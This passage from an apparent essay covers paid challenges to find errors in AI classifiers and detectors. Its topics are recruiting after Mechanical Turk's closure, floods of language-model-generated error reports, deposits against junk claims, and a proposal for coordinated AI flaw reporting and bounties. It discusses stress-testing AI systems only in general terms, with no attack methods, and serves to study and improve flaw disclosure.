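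The last item on that list gives the company a lot of discretion. A standard contract repeats many phrases, yet lawyers write it for people to read. A columnist might publish a parody of a chatbot's style, which is human writing but likely to fool the detector. The 2020 cutoff rules out most parodies, but for the $100 prize, whoever reviews the claim decides. People who may run thousands of scans for one possible payment would want to know beforehand whether such texts qualify.

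### Recruiting after Mechanical Turk

Amazon shut down Mechanical Turk in two steps. In July 2026, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support* that the service would stop accepting new users. Amazon said at the time that existing customers could continue as normal (Сизов, 2026, *Amazon припинить приймати нових клієнтів для Mechanical Turk*). By late August, Mechanical Turk displayed a notice of its September closure, citing an unspecified "assessment".

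Other sites still offer paid research participants, but usually at higher rates. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues paid about $10.25 an hour on Prolific. At that rate, the old top bonus of 50 cents pays for just under three minutes of work, so organisers would have to raise it unless searchers could find confident errors that quickly.

Сизов cites a 2023 analysis which found that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to do their tasks. This need not matter for searchers, because a hateful page that the classifier labels as acceptable is a real error however the searcher found it. Language models have already replaced searchers in some experiments. Their use by judges is a bigger problem, because a judge who relies on a language model may repeat the classifier's mistake and reject a correct claim.

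### Reports that take longer to check than to write

Language models also let people send in far more claims. For decades, Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has paid readers $2.56 for each error they find in his books. Newsroom America (2026) reported in November that Knuth had temporarily stopped accepting error reports because readers with language models could produce them faster than he could check them. The article described a similar crisis in the software industry, where companies pay outsiders to report bugs.

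A flood of automated submissions would be a problem even if every report were correct, because someone would still have to read each one, compare it with the original and decide whether to pay. When many reports are wrong, the judging cost per confirmed error rises quickly. In the hate speech test, that cost was an estimated 28 cents. If automated submissions reduced the success rate to 1%, it would rise to $7.50, with no change in the bonus. An intern can review about 1,600 pages in an eight-hour day, but a program could submit that many in minutes.

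Organisers can use software for the checks it does reliably. GPTZero can run every submitted text through its detector and reject those rated below 75% AI before a person looks at them. It can't use the detector to determine whether a person wrote the remaining texts.

A refundable deposit would discourage careless claims. Suppose a searcher puts down 10 cents a page, loses it if the judge rejects the page, and gets it back with another 50 cents if the judge confirms the error. Someone who submits junk and succeeds once in a hundred tries loses an average of 9.4 cents a page, while someone who is right nine times in ten gains an average of 44 cents. But honest beginners may not want to risk money with a stranger, and they may be the ones who know about an obscure forum nobody else has tried.

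### Paying for a documented flaw

A fuller report can also take less time to check. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (March 2025) summarised a proposal by 34 authors for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, meaning systems used for many different tasks. The proposal recommends that developers pay "flaw bounties" and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Many developers already pay for reports of security bugs but often exclude other failures. The proposal would include those failures too.

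Under the proposal, a researcher would use a standard form to identify the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and name the policy it violates. For a flaw in a system's outputs, the researcher should also state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. This requirement would suit a "Beat the Machine" challenge. A searcher could report one blind spot instead of 80 separate errors, submitting 100 pages from it and claiming that the classifier gets 80 wrong. If the claim were true, a judge who read 20 pages chosen at random would expect to find about 16 errors. If the judge found only two, they could reject the claim without reading the rest.

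Longpre and Appel also propose a central body that would pass each report to every company it affects, because similar systems often share the same flaw. The 710 pairs that fooled all six of Google's classifiers are a small example of this. Brand safety providers could share their blind spots this way, although a provider that had paid for a discovery might not want to give it to competitors.
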